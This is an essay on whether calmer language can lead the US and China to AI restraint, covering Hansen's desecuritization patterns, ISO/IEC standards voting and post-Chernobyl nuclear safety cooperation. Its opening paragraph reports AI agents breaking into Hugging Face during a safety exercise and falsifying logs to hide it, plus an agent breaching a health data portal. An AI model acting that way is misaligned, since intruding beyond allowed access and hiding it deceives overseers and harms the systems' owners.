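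Uncontrolled AI is a more promising common danger. It resembles Wæver's case in which Europeans treated their own history of war as the threat. Hansen observes that such a threat leads people to examine themselves, because its source lies in their own conduct. Some incidents in 2026 were of this kind. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No foreign enemy was to blame in either case. An American official who calls such systems the common danger has to ask what American companies are doing, and may then ask them for restraint.

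Hansen doubts whether a danger of this kind is enough like an enemy to hold a political community together, and the doubt applies at least as strongly to faulty software. A politician could also avoid the self-examination by saying that it is the rival's systems that are uncontrolled. If the replacement lasted, governments could cooperate more easily, but they would still be treating something as a threat to survival, so AI would not have returned to ordinary political bargaining.

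### Rearticulation

Rearticulation removes an issue from the security agenda by offering a political solution to the grievance or danger that put it there. Hansen gives the example of the 1987 Murmansk Initiative, in which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to move non-military questions in the Arctic from national security policy back to normal politics. The border between Denmark and Germany, which the two sides fought over in the nineteenth century, is an even clearer case. A referendum in 1920 and later policies protecting the minority on each side settled the dispute so thoroughly that the border is hardly a political question today.

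Countries have different grievances over AI, so an offer that satisfies one may not help another. Many poorer states fear they will lack the computing power and skills to benefit from the technology. China objects to American controls on advanced chips, while the United States fears losing its military and economic lead to China.

China's best-known offer addresses the first group. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China suggested basing it in that city. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and he promised to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. The offer treats AI mainly as a matter of development. Help with training, equipment and models addresses the concerns of governments whose main complaint is exclusion.

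It does not address the American grievance and may aggravate it. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at the same conference in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators then claimed that Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Even if they are wrong about American motives, their claim shows that people in China also count these partnerships as gains in a contest. Washington could accept the proposed organization as a forum for development and still see it as a bid for influence.

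Access to technology can also fail to satisfy the state that receives it. The United States allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licence. Mint reports that Bessent said in November there had been few Chinese orders because China was trying to develop competing chips. If he is right, China's complaint is partly about depending on the United States, and more American chips would not resolve it. A settlement would have to give China some assurance about future supply, which Washington would see as giving up leverage.

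The historical examples also give limited reason for optimism. Hansen notes that the Soviet Union was close to economic and political bankruptcy when Gorbachev changed course, and that Germany had just lost a world war when it accepted the referendum. Neither the United States nor China is in that position over AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's report that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Two competitors that both expect to gain from the next few years have little reason to settle now.

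Rearticulation can also fail. Hansen argues that nobody can declare a conflict finally solved, because later politicians can revive old quarrels, and that a supposed solution may leave the original grievance in place. A country that joined an AI partnership to get computing power and received only training courses could fairly say that its original grievance remained.

Of the four patterns, rearticulation comes closest to restraint that requires sacrifice, because a settlement consists of concessions. The United States might relax controls that protect its lead, for example, and China might accept inspections that expose its laboratories. Rearticulation therefore gives little support to the hope that calm language can produce restraint without sacrifice, since the governments would have to make these concessions before they could speak of the issue as settled.

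Shared access could also be dangerous, because more countries would have capable models that someone could misuse or lose control of. An offer of benefits addresses this danger only if it also requires the recipient to test the models and protect them from theft.

### Silencing

An issue can leave the security agenda because people stop discussing it. Hansen's example comes from Megan MacKenzie's research on Sierra Leone after its civil war. International organizations and their local partners treated male former fighters as people who might restart the war, and paid for programmes to bring them back into civilian life. They described female former fighters as abductees, camp followers or sex slaves. The women therefore no longer counted as a danger and missed out on the money and attention the men received.

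Hansen warns against applying this label too widely. Most issues never reach the security agenda, and calling all of them silenced would make the concept useless. The women of Sierra Leone qualify because they had belonged to armed forces that people regarded as a threat. An AI danger is silenced in this sense only if somebody first treated it as a security matter and then stopped talking about it.

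The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 meets part of this test. At the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments had warned that the most capable AI systems might cause catastrophic harm. The hosts in Paris gave more attention to investment, jobs, public benefit and the environmental cost of AI, and the final statement promised inclusive and sustainable AI. About sixty countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. Catastrophic risk became a marginal topic at the meeting, although a panel of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio had published an international report on it for the summit.

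For the French hosts, that looks like partial silencing combined with a move into ordinary politics. Governments debated jobs and energy in public, as Hansen thinks they should, while the warning that had brought them together fifteen months earlier received little attention. The speech by JD Vance, the American vice president, is a case of replacement, with a rival taking the place of the hazard. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and then warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian states.

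Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. The government announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns. The institute would not focus on freedom of speech. It has continued to study how developers might lose control of AI.

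The most serious dangers stayed on the institute's agenda, and the new name brought them closer to the language of security, so the renaming was neither silencing nor desecuritization. It resembles replacement only in emphasis, because the government now spoke more about people who would misuse AI than about systems that might fail. Bias lost standing, but few people had ever treated it as a threat to national survival, so this was a change of priorities rather than silencing in Hansen's sense.

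In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change is best described as an incomplete replacement. Foreign systems receive more attention and the general safety of American ones less, but the center still tests American models for some of the same dangers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, which, on its own, sounds like an attempt at desecuritization. But the department also told the center to evaluate dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws and hostile foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. That autumn, the center published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

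The names are therefore a poor guide to the work. An institute with "security" in its title studies accidents, and a center for "standards and innovation" looks for foreign interference. Another government assessing whether it could cooperate with either would learn more from the body's tests, staff and what it is allowed to share.

Keeping an issue out of public debate sometimes has advantages. Hansen considers the possibility that an issue has become so alarming that any public debate would push it back into emergency treatment. Leaving it to technical staff might then work as a "strategic time-out". For example, engineers from two rival states might compare test methods more freely if no minister gave speeches about the issue.

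The disadvantage is that an unresolved danger can return when governments are less prepared. In communist Yugoslavia, the authorities suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed during the Second World War. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, politicians revived the memory to rally people against their neighbours. The AI dangers that received little attention in Paris were back on the agenda of two presidents nineteen months later, after agents had broken into real networks. Nobody can show that a different summit would have prevented those incidents, but the governments began to plan a warning channel only after they happened.

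### Security practices that outlast a change of words

Some security policies no longer need anyone to argue for them. Hansen describes institutionalized securitizations, in which an audience accepted the claim of a threat so often, or so long ago, that officials now act on it routinely. These are harder to reverse than a new claim because an official checking an export application against a list of restricted products, for example, makes no public argument that critics could answer.

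American controls on AI chips have become an institution of this kind. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury was thus tightening the controls in the same month that it was leading the dialogue on shared risks. Treasury Secretary Bessent had given his speech about risk management six days before the rule was issued.

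One explanation is that the controls have their own staff, legal authority and supporters, and continue whatever the president says to Xi. The other is that officials have softened their language without changing their aims, which Hansen calls "strategic self-moderation". In her example, politicians stop calling immigrants a threat and instead say that they would be "better helped in their own environments", while border controls stay just as strict. The chip rule fits both explanations. Either way, Chinese officials can see that American policy treats China's access to computing power as a danger, and they have reason to trust that policy more than a friendly speech.

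To undo such a practice, someone must bring it back into public debate. Hansen argues that once people notice and question a security practice, the politicians responsible must either defend it openly or cut it back. In the case of chip controls, a legislature could require the government to state every few years what danger each restriction addresses and whether it has worked. Legislators would then have to talk about threats for a while, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hoped to desecuritize AI by changing the vocabulary. The evidence for a restriction is also often classified, which makes public debate harder.

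Cooperative practices can also become routine. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful during periods of tension if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information. He suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety institutions could run it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. If engineers on both sides had exchanged warnings every month for several years, a new president who called the other country an enemy would have to decide whether to order them to stop. The channel announced in September 2026 does not yet have the protection of an established routine, because neither government has said publicly who would answer a call.

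## Technical standards as a channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese engineers already meet regularly on the committees that write technical standards. A standard is an agreed document that defines a term, describes how to carry out a test, or specifies how to build a product so that it works with other companies' products. Standards allow a phone bought in Chengdu to connect to a network in Chicago. Committees have also published standards on AI terms and on managing AI risks, and one is now drafting a standard for reporting AI incidents.

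Standards work suits rivals for practical reasons. Many of the same experts attend meeting after meeting and learn how their counterparts think. The subjects are narrow, so a group can spend a week defining "incident" without discussing political disputes such as Taiwan. The work also requires little trust. Two laboratories can agree on how to measure whether a model can break into a hospital's network even if each doubts the other's results.

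No one on a technical standards committee has to call AI a threat or China an enemy. If calm language alone can lead to restraint that requires sacrifice, there should be some sign of it in these committees' work.

### The functionalist hope

The theory behind this hope is called functionalism. David Mitrany, who gave it its classic form in 1943, thought states were more likely to reach peace by running practical services together, such as railways and shipping, than by signing a grand political settlement. Ernst Haas later studied how six European countries pooled their coal and steel industries in the 1950s. He argued that cooperation in one sector creates pressure to cooperate in the next, a process known as spillover.

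In the most ambitious form of spillover, cooperation on low politics (technical and economic matters that don't affect national survival) leads to cooperation on high politics (war and security). For AI, engineers might first agree on how to describe an incident. Officials would then use that description to warn each other, and governments used to these warnings would find it easier to agree on limits.

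*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies to AI an objection from Tom Casier's research on relations between the European Union and Russia. Casier found that trade, energy deals and educational exchanges could continue while security relations fell into confrontation, but rarely eased the confrontation. He explained this with a theory from social psychology that people think concretely about what is close to them and abstractly about what is distant. An engineer who has argued over a clause with a Chinese colleague thinks about that colleague, while a president who seldom deals with the other side thinks about "China" as a single actor with fixed intentions. The engineer's experience does little to change the president's view. Security conflict can disrupt practical cooperation, but usually because a government decides that it should, for example by imposing sanctions.

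Casier's argument is partly encouraging for standards, because a committee can keep meeting through a crisis if technical work is fairly independent of security policy. But he published it in 2020, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments chose to end that independence and cut much of the trade he had described.

The coal and steel community is also a very favourable case for spillover. Its members had already decided to bind themselves to one another, and the United States protected them all. The United States and China have made no such decision. The European example therefore shows what technical cooperation can do among governments that already want closer ties, but it is a poor guide to whether such cooperation can make governments want them.

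### Who sits on the committees

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of a joint technical committee run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, represents the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, represents China. Experts from companies, universities and public agencies do most of the drafting.

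Governments have a more direct role in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are states, and a much smaller one in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association in which individuals and companies write the standards. An engineer from a Chinese company could therefore meet the same American counterpart in SC 42, the ITU and the IEEE, under different rules each time. The American could not promise in any of them that the United States would delay a model. The Chinese official on SC 42 works for the state but also cannot commit the country's armed forces or its AI companies.

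Government institutes that test AI models have a separate group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China. Chinese institutions have since formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

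In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of a global AI safety network dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the decision as one of several similar changes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed it to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

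The group dropped "safety" from its name and chose a very mild one, but its membership did not change. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the same ten members in its account of a later meeting in Seoul, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members had not offered the new name as an invitation to Beijing, so this does not prove that softer language fails to attract a rival.

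China can still use some of the network's work. Around the time of the Seoul meeting, the members finished their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and bring out everything a model can do. The guidance is public, so Chinese laboratories can follow it too. Canada's institute argued for as much openness about evaluations as possible, but said evaluators should withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical or biological weapons. If institutes in friendly countries have reason to withhold such data from each other, Chinese and American institutes are unlikely to exchange it.

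### A severity scale goes to the vote

The incident channel that the two presidents announced in September 2026 has no public threshold for sending a warning. A common severity scale would help, because "a level 4 incident" would mean the same thing to the people on duty in both capitals. Parts of such a scale already exist. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, classifies incidents and hazards by the severity of the harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes rating harm on five levels. If an incident fell below the threshold, officials would still check whether the harm had to be contained across borders, whether it was irreversible and affected other countries, and whether a near miss had exposed a risk that other developers shared.

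If a national standards body proposed making a five-level scale an international standard, the proposal would follow the procedure in the Directives of ISO/IEC (2026). Rossi (2026) told ISO's members in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that the new edition would apply from 5 October 2026.

The national bodies would first vote on whether to start work on the scale, normally over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members that voted would have to agree. In a committee with seventeen or more participating members, at least five of those in favour would also have to supply experts.

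The experts would then start to disagree seriously as they prepared a working draft. One might put a hospital that loses its records for a day at level 3, and another at level 4. Governments that mean different things by AI "safety" would also disagree about which harms belonged on the scale. The committee would circulate the draft for comment, usually for eight weeks, and could repeat this until the chair judged there was consensus. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair must try to resolve such opposition but may continue if the attempt fails, so neither the United States nor China has a veto.

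All national bodies, including those that do not participate in the committee, would then have twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. The draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. The table applies this rule to thirty countries, all of them participating members.

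| Yes | No | Abstaining | Yes share | No share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 0 | 70.0% | 30.0% | Fails |
| 22 | 8 | 0 | 73.3% | 26.7% | Fails |
| 23 | 7 | 0 | 76.7% | 23.3% | Passes |
| 21 | 7 | 2 | 75.0% | 25.0% | Passes |

If 21 members vote for the scale and 9 vote against it, the scale fails. It has one vote more than the two-thirds requirement, but at most seven of the thirty votes can be against. When only participating members vote, this cap on negative votes in effect raises the requirement to three-quarters. A country that wanted to block the scale would need allies, and the sponsor could win by persuading two of the nine opponents to abstain.

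Negative votes without technical comments do not count either. If two of the nine opponents gave no reason except distrust of the sponsor, the result would become 21 to 7 and the scale would pass. This is the closest thing in the Directives to a rule of desecuritization, because a delegate who sees the scale as a rival's trick has to find a fault in something like the definition of level 4 for the vote to count. An experienced delegate will probably find one, so the political objection may survive in technical form, but the committee then has a specific complaint it can try to address.

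If the draft is rejected, the committee could still publish the scale as a Technical Specification, a weaker type of document for subjects still under development. Approval requires only two-thirds of the participating members voting, so a vote of 21 to 9 would be enough. Committees may publish competing Technical Specifications as long as they do not conflict with an existing international standard, so two blocs that could not agree on one scale might each get a specification for their own.

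If the enquiry draft passed but still needed technical changes, the national bodies would vote again over six weeks under the same two conditions, and publication would follow within six more weeks. The three ballots and one round of comments normally take 38 weeks in total, not counting drafting time. ISO and the IEC cancel a project that has not reached the last ballot after 36 months, though the committee can get one extension of up to a year.

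### The real project

The closest real counterpart to this imaginary scale is ISO/IEC 25870, a planned standard for what an AI incident report should contain. Work on it began in 2023 in an expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, whose 44 member countries do not include China. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a notice from the British standards body, its proposers feared that countries would otherwise build separate frameworks that would be much harder to align later.

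The OECD published the group's results in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), and in spring 2025 it asked SC 42 to make them an international standard. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation by the project's editor, Garris, says that the original 29 items of information had grown to 36 in the working draft and gives 19 October 2027 as the target date. If the committee meets that date, it will be about four years after the expert group started and more than a year after the presidents' incident channel began.

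The delay has already allowed some of the fragmentation that the proposal was meant to prevent. ETSI, a European standards organization, published its own specification for incident reports in March 2026 (*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2*, 2026). The pace of the incident project is not unusual. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) gave itself 36 months for a single amendment to its framework for machine-learning systems.

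China belongs to SC 42, so its experts can now comment on a text that others began without them. But Garris gives compatibility with the OECD's framework as a guiding principle, which limits how much those experts can change. A Chinese delegate might reasonably conclude that China is being asked to approve what other countries have already agreed.

Garris also acknowledges that the standard will not settle who must report which incidents, or to whom. The definition of an incident includes near misses, which would be valuable in a warning system, but a company could adopt every item on the form and never file a report. In its notice, BSI presents this flexibility as an advantage because each country can fit the form to its own law. The flexibility probably also helped so many countries agree.

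### Choosing work that gives little away

A government that wants to work with a rival on AI safety has to ask what the rival might gain. Under existing checks, researchers look up a partner on a sanctions list or ask about military links, but they get little guidance on which kinds of safety research are more dangerous to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to fill this gap by asking whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities (everywhere or for the rival in particular), leak sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

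Bucknall and colleagues applied these tests to research on verification, shared protocols, research infrastructure and model evaluation. They found verification and protocols less challenging than the other two. Infrastructure is harder because a shared computing cluster bought for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. Evaluation is harder because it can reveal techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can draw on secrets about a country's own networks. Testing whether models produce false or biased content carries less of this risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not conclude that rivals should avoid infrastructure or evaluation.

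In the paper, "protocols" means written procedures and best practices, including standards for reporting incidents. These are fairly safe to work on together because they mostly record what all sides already know, so they give a rival little new information. There is plenty of common material, since leading Chinese developers have signed a set of safety commitments, as many Western ones have. But a document that records existing practice may also require very little of anyone, a drawback the paper does not dwell on.

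Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the equipment behind it, such as how much computing power a developer used in a training run. It is much more closely connected to restraint than shared vocabulary is. If two governments agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want to know whether the other was complying, and shared vocabulary could not show that. Developing the checks together would give both sides more reason to believe the results.

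An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre might also learn how the building is protected, and a partner who helps design a check might build in a secret way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over member countries but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI check could similarly measure one thing, such as how much computing power a training run had used, and reveal as little else as possible. These methods are at an early stage, particularly those that would rely on the chips themselves.

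The paper's ranking is a careful judgement by 22 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio. It covers the risks of cooperation, and they explicitly left the benefits for later work. One of their examples of rivals cooperating on dangerous technology is from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The device was simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, and each country was safer if the other had it. Neither had to give up a weapon, though, so the example is much stronger evidence that enemies can exchange technical knowledge than that such exchange leads to limits on weapons.

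### When the other company is on a list

Companies also compete in standards bodies. A company whose patented method becomes part of a standard can charge others for using it, although ISO and the IEC ask for licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A company also saves money when an international standard matches what it already makes. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and firms tend to use standards work to advance their own interests. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones, and according to Bucknall and colleagues, China has used these rules to justify imposing ITU standards promoted largely by Chinese actors on foreign companies. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential bodies still work well.

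American export controls damaged the channel more directly. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, which required American companies to get a licence before sending it goods, software or technology. Explaining a design at a standards meeting could count as sending technology. The department soon issued a temporary licence covering work on 5G standards, and in June 2020 it issued a rule allowing companies to share certain low-level technology with Huawei in standards organizations.

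The 2020 rule did not solve the problem because, as the department later explained in the Federal Register (2024), it covered only Huawei and its affiliates, while other listed companies were taking part in the same committees. Because participants often do not know who employs the others in the room, American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and some bodies began to regard the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

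A further rule in September 2022 extended the permission to other companies on the list, but only to those listed under one provision. It did not cover the more than 400 others that the department had listed under different provisions since June 2020. The department amended the rules again in July 2024. Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that certain technology released for standards work is now outside the export rules, whichever listed company receives it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024) traces the change to companies' comments on the earlier restrictions.

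The department called the loss of American participation in standards work a threat to national security, because other countries were "racing to replace" American leadership with their own. It judged this threat much greater than the risk of releasing some low-level technology. It did not say that standards work was harmless or that Huawei deserved trust. American engineers got permission to sit with their Chinese counterparts because officials had made this security argument. Functionalists hope that technical cooperation will ease political conflict between states, but in this case the cooperation depended on a government decision about national security.

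Such decisions can also change quickly. In 2025 the department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The 2024 exemption protects standards meetings from some of this uncertainty, but it covers only certain kinds of technology, and participants must intend to publish the resulting standard. That requirement is easy to meet for a severity scale but could be much harder to meet for verification devices built into advanced chips, because the United States restricts chip technology to keep China behind. American engineers could therefore be least free to discuss the research most relevant to a limit on AI.

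### From a common test to a decision to stop

ISO and the IEC cannot make a company use a standard, but governments can write it into law and customers can refuse to buy from companies that ignore it. Without such pressure, a developer is likely to adopt the standards that help it sell its products and put off those that would delay a release.

Two countries can follow the same testing standard and still disagree about which models to allow. In the earlier example of a model that can break into hospital networks, a health minister wanted to block the model's release if it succeeded in one test intrusion out of ten. Chinese and American experts could write a good standard for that test, specifying the practice network, the number of attempts, how much help the model may receive and what counts as success. Both countries might then test the same model and find that it succeeds 15 percent of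 the time. If one country has set its limit at 10 percent and the other at 50, only the second will allow the model to be sold.

The experts could also try to put the limit into the standard. Bucknall and colleagues list, among possible subjects for multilateral work, the point at which a model's risk becomes unacceptable and what should happen when a model reaches it. But the committee would then be deciding which company loses a product instead of recording shared knowledge, and delegates who had been happy to discuss test networks would ask their governments for instructions. Under the voting rule, a quarter of the votes plus one would be enough to block the limit.

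Standards can still make a later political agreement easier to carry out. A treaty that required developers to withhold a model after a level 4 incident wouldn't work without a definition of level 4, and negotiators short of time could use one that Chinese and American experts had already tested. Governments could also use the standards before any treaty exists. If each government made its own companies report serious incidents, as Triolo thinks the new channel requires, officials could take the reporting threshold from the common scale and the contents of a report from the international form. Developers would then have to tell officials about failures they would prefer to keep quiet, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than giving up the model.

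## Engineering safety: what nuclear cooperation after Chernobyl achieved

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents and to let foreign experts criticize their safety rules. Several countries also shut down reactors that could have kept producing electricity. Closing a working power station is a far larger sacrifice than adopting a standard form for incident reports, so the nuclear case is a serious test of whether discussing a risk in engineering terms can lead governments to give up something valuable.

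Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. It was an RBMK, a type of reactor in which the nuclear reaction can speed up instead of slowing down when its cooling water boils. The graphite tips of the control rods made this worse by briefly adding power as the rods went in. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The contamination displaced more than 300,000 people, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

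### Five arrangements in eight years

In a television address on 14 May, Mikhail Gorbachev accused the West of exploiting the accident for propaganda but also proposed an international warning system. That August, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov spent hours explaining the accident to foreign experts in Vienna at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The delegation's report was unusually frank for a Soviet document, though it put most of the blame on the plant's operators. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised that account and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Although the Soviet report was incomplete, it gave engineers abroad an explanation they could check against their own plants.

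Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The first, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), responded to the Soviet Union's two days of silence. It applies when an accident releases, or probably will release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must then tell the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" what happened, when and where. It must promptly follow with fuller data, including the suspected cause, the weather and any radiation measurements. Each member must also have a contact point that is available at all hours.

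No one inspects countries for unreported accidents. The IAEA passes on the notifications it receives. If two members cannot settle a dispute within a year, either may take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a clause lets states exempt themselves from this when they join. Uzbekistan made a declaration under that clause in 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

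Neighbouring countries can detect fallout, which partly substitutes for inspections. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and European scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

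The second convention, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), deals with help after an accident. A member may ask any other member for experts or equipment. The other government has to reply promptly, but it may refuse or ask for payment. The country receiving help directs the work on its own territory and normally takes over any legal claims against the helpers. These terms remove some practical obstacles in an emergency and require very little of members beforehand.

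The companies and state bodies that ran the plants organized separately, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Nearly all of the 150 authorities operating plants in 31 countries came to sign its charter, according to organizers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. They modelled many of its programmes on an American operators' institute set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* explains.

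WANO relies mainly on peer review. Staff from other companies' plants visit a power station, compare its practices with the best they know, and tell its managers what to improve. The first team went to the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. Chief executives now receive a numerical rating after a review, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. WANO keeps its discussions confidential so that operators will speak openly about their mistakes. It cannot fine or close a plant, so a poor rating puts pressure on managers through professional embarrassment and the fear of an accident.

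At their Munich summit in July 1992, G7 leaders agreed on a programme to improve Soviet-designed reactors. It paid for urgent repairs, better training and stronger regulators, and raised the possibility of replacing the least safe plants. The programme was a political commitment under which donors could check how their money was spent and withhold further funds, but could not order a government to close a reactor.

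### Why the 1994 convention has no penalties

The last of the five arrangements, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, covers the everyday running of power stations. According to Jankowitsch and Flakus in *International convention on nuclear safety*, legal and technical experts from about fifty countries negotiated it between 1992 and 1994. By October 1992 the experts had agreed that the convention should have an "incentive character".

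The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) obliges each member to license and inspect its nuclear power plants, and to give its regulator the power to suspend or revoke a licence. The regulator must be effectively separate from anyone who promotes nuclear power. Members must also submit a report before each review meeting, held at least every three years, and answer other governments' questions about it.

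*A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) explains how this is supposed to change behaviour. If many governments raise the same concern about a country's report, its officials learn that something probably needs fixing, and over several rounds national standards should converge. The debates are confidential, and the public receives only a summary that all the members have approved. Members who disagree about what the convention requires must consult each other at a meeting. Unlike the notification convention, this one does not offer even an optional route to a court.

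A convention with penalties would have needed someone to decide when a plant had failed, so it would have needed detailed rules to fit many different reactor designs. The members accepted only general principles and insisted that each state remain responsible for safety. Penalties would also have given officials a reason to hide faults. The worst outcome would have been for countries with dangerous reactors to stay out, because those were the countries whose neighbours most wanted them to join. The softer approach has succeeded in attracting members. By April 2026, 95 countries had ratified the convention, according to NTI, an American research organization.

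The convention's effect on safety is harder to establish. In 2010 Japan reported to the other members that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant the following March. Hibbs concludes that Japan had probably not been meeting the standards on regulatory independence and the safe siting of plants. The convention may have raised safety elsewhere, but he thinks nobody can really quantify that.

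### Why eight reactors closed early

A 1993 European Commission study judged two Soviet reactor designs insufficiently safe and impossible to upgrade: the RBMK, the type used at Chernobyl, and the VVER 440/230, an early pressurized water reactor. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia later agreed to close eight of these reactors ahead of schedule. The dates below come from the European Court of Auditors' *EU Financial Assistance for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Plants* (2011).

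| Reactor | Planned end of life | Closed | Years given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1, Bulgaria | 2004 | 2002 | 2 |
| Kozloduy 2, Bulgaria | 2005 | 2002 | 3 |
| Kozloduy 3, Bulgaria | 2011 | 2006 | 5 |
| Kozloduy 4, Bulgaria | 2011 | 2006 | 5 |
| Ignalina 1, Lithuania | 2013 | 2004 | 9 |
| Ignalina 2, Lithuania | 2017 | 2009 | 8 |
| Bohunice V1 unit 1, Slovakia | 2008 | 2006 | 2 |
| Bohunice V1 unit 2, Slovakia | 2010 | 2008 | 2 |

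The three countries gave up a total of 36 years of reactor operation, 17 of them in Lithuania. The loss was probably greater, since operators often run reactors past their original design life.

Safety review determined which reactors were on the list, but it cannot explain the closures by itself. Russia modified its reactors of both types and ran them for decades after the study, and several RBMKs were still operating in the 2020s. Armenia restarted a close relative of the VVER 440/230 in 1995 and kept it running. Both countries belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which says that a plant should close if its owner cannot make it safe enough, but lets governments consider energy needs and economic impact when deciding the timing.

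General safety aid from the West does not explain the difference either, since the European Court of Auditors lists Russia and Armenia among the countries that received European assistance from the early 1990s. Unlike them, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia wanted to join the European Union (EU). They promised the closures during their membership negotiations, and the European Court of Auditors (2016) later called decommissioning the reactors a condition of accession. Bulgaria shut Kozloduy 3 and 4 on 31 December 2006 and joined the EU on 1 January 2007.

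Lithuania's case shows how much pressure the condition exerted. The Ignalina plant produced most of the country's electricity. In a referendum in October 2008, about nine in ten voters wanted to keep it open longer, but turnout fell just short of the required 50 percent. The government closed the last reactor on schedule in 2009.

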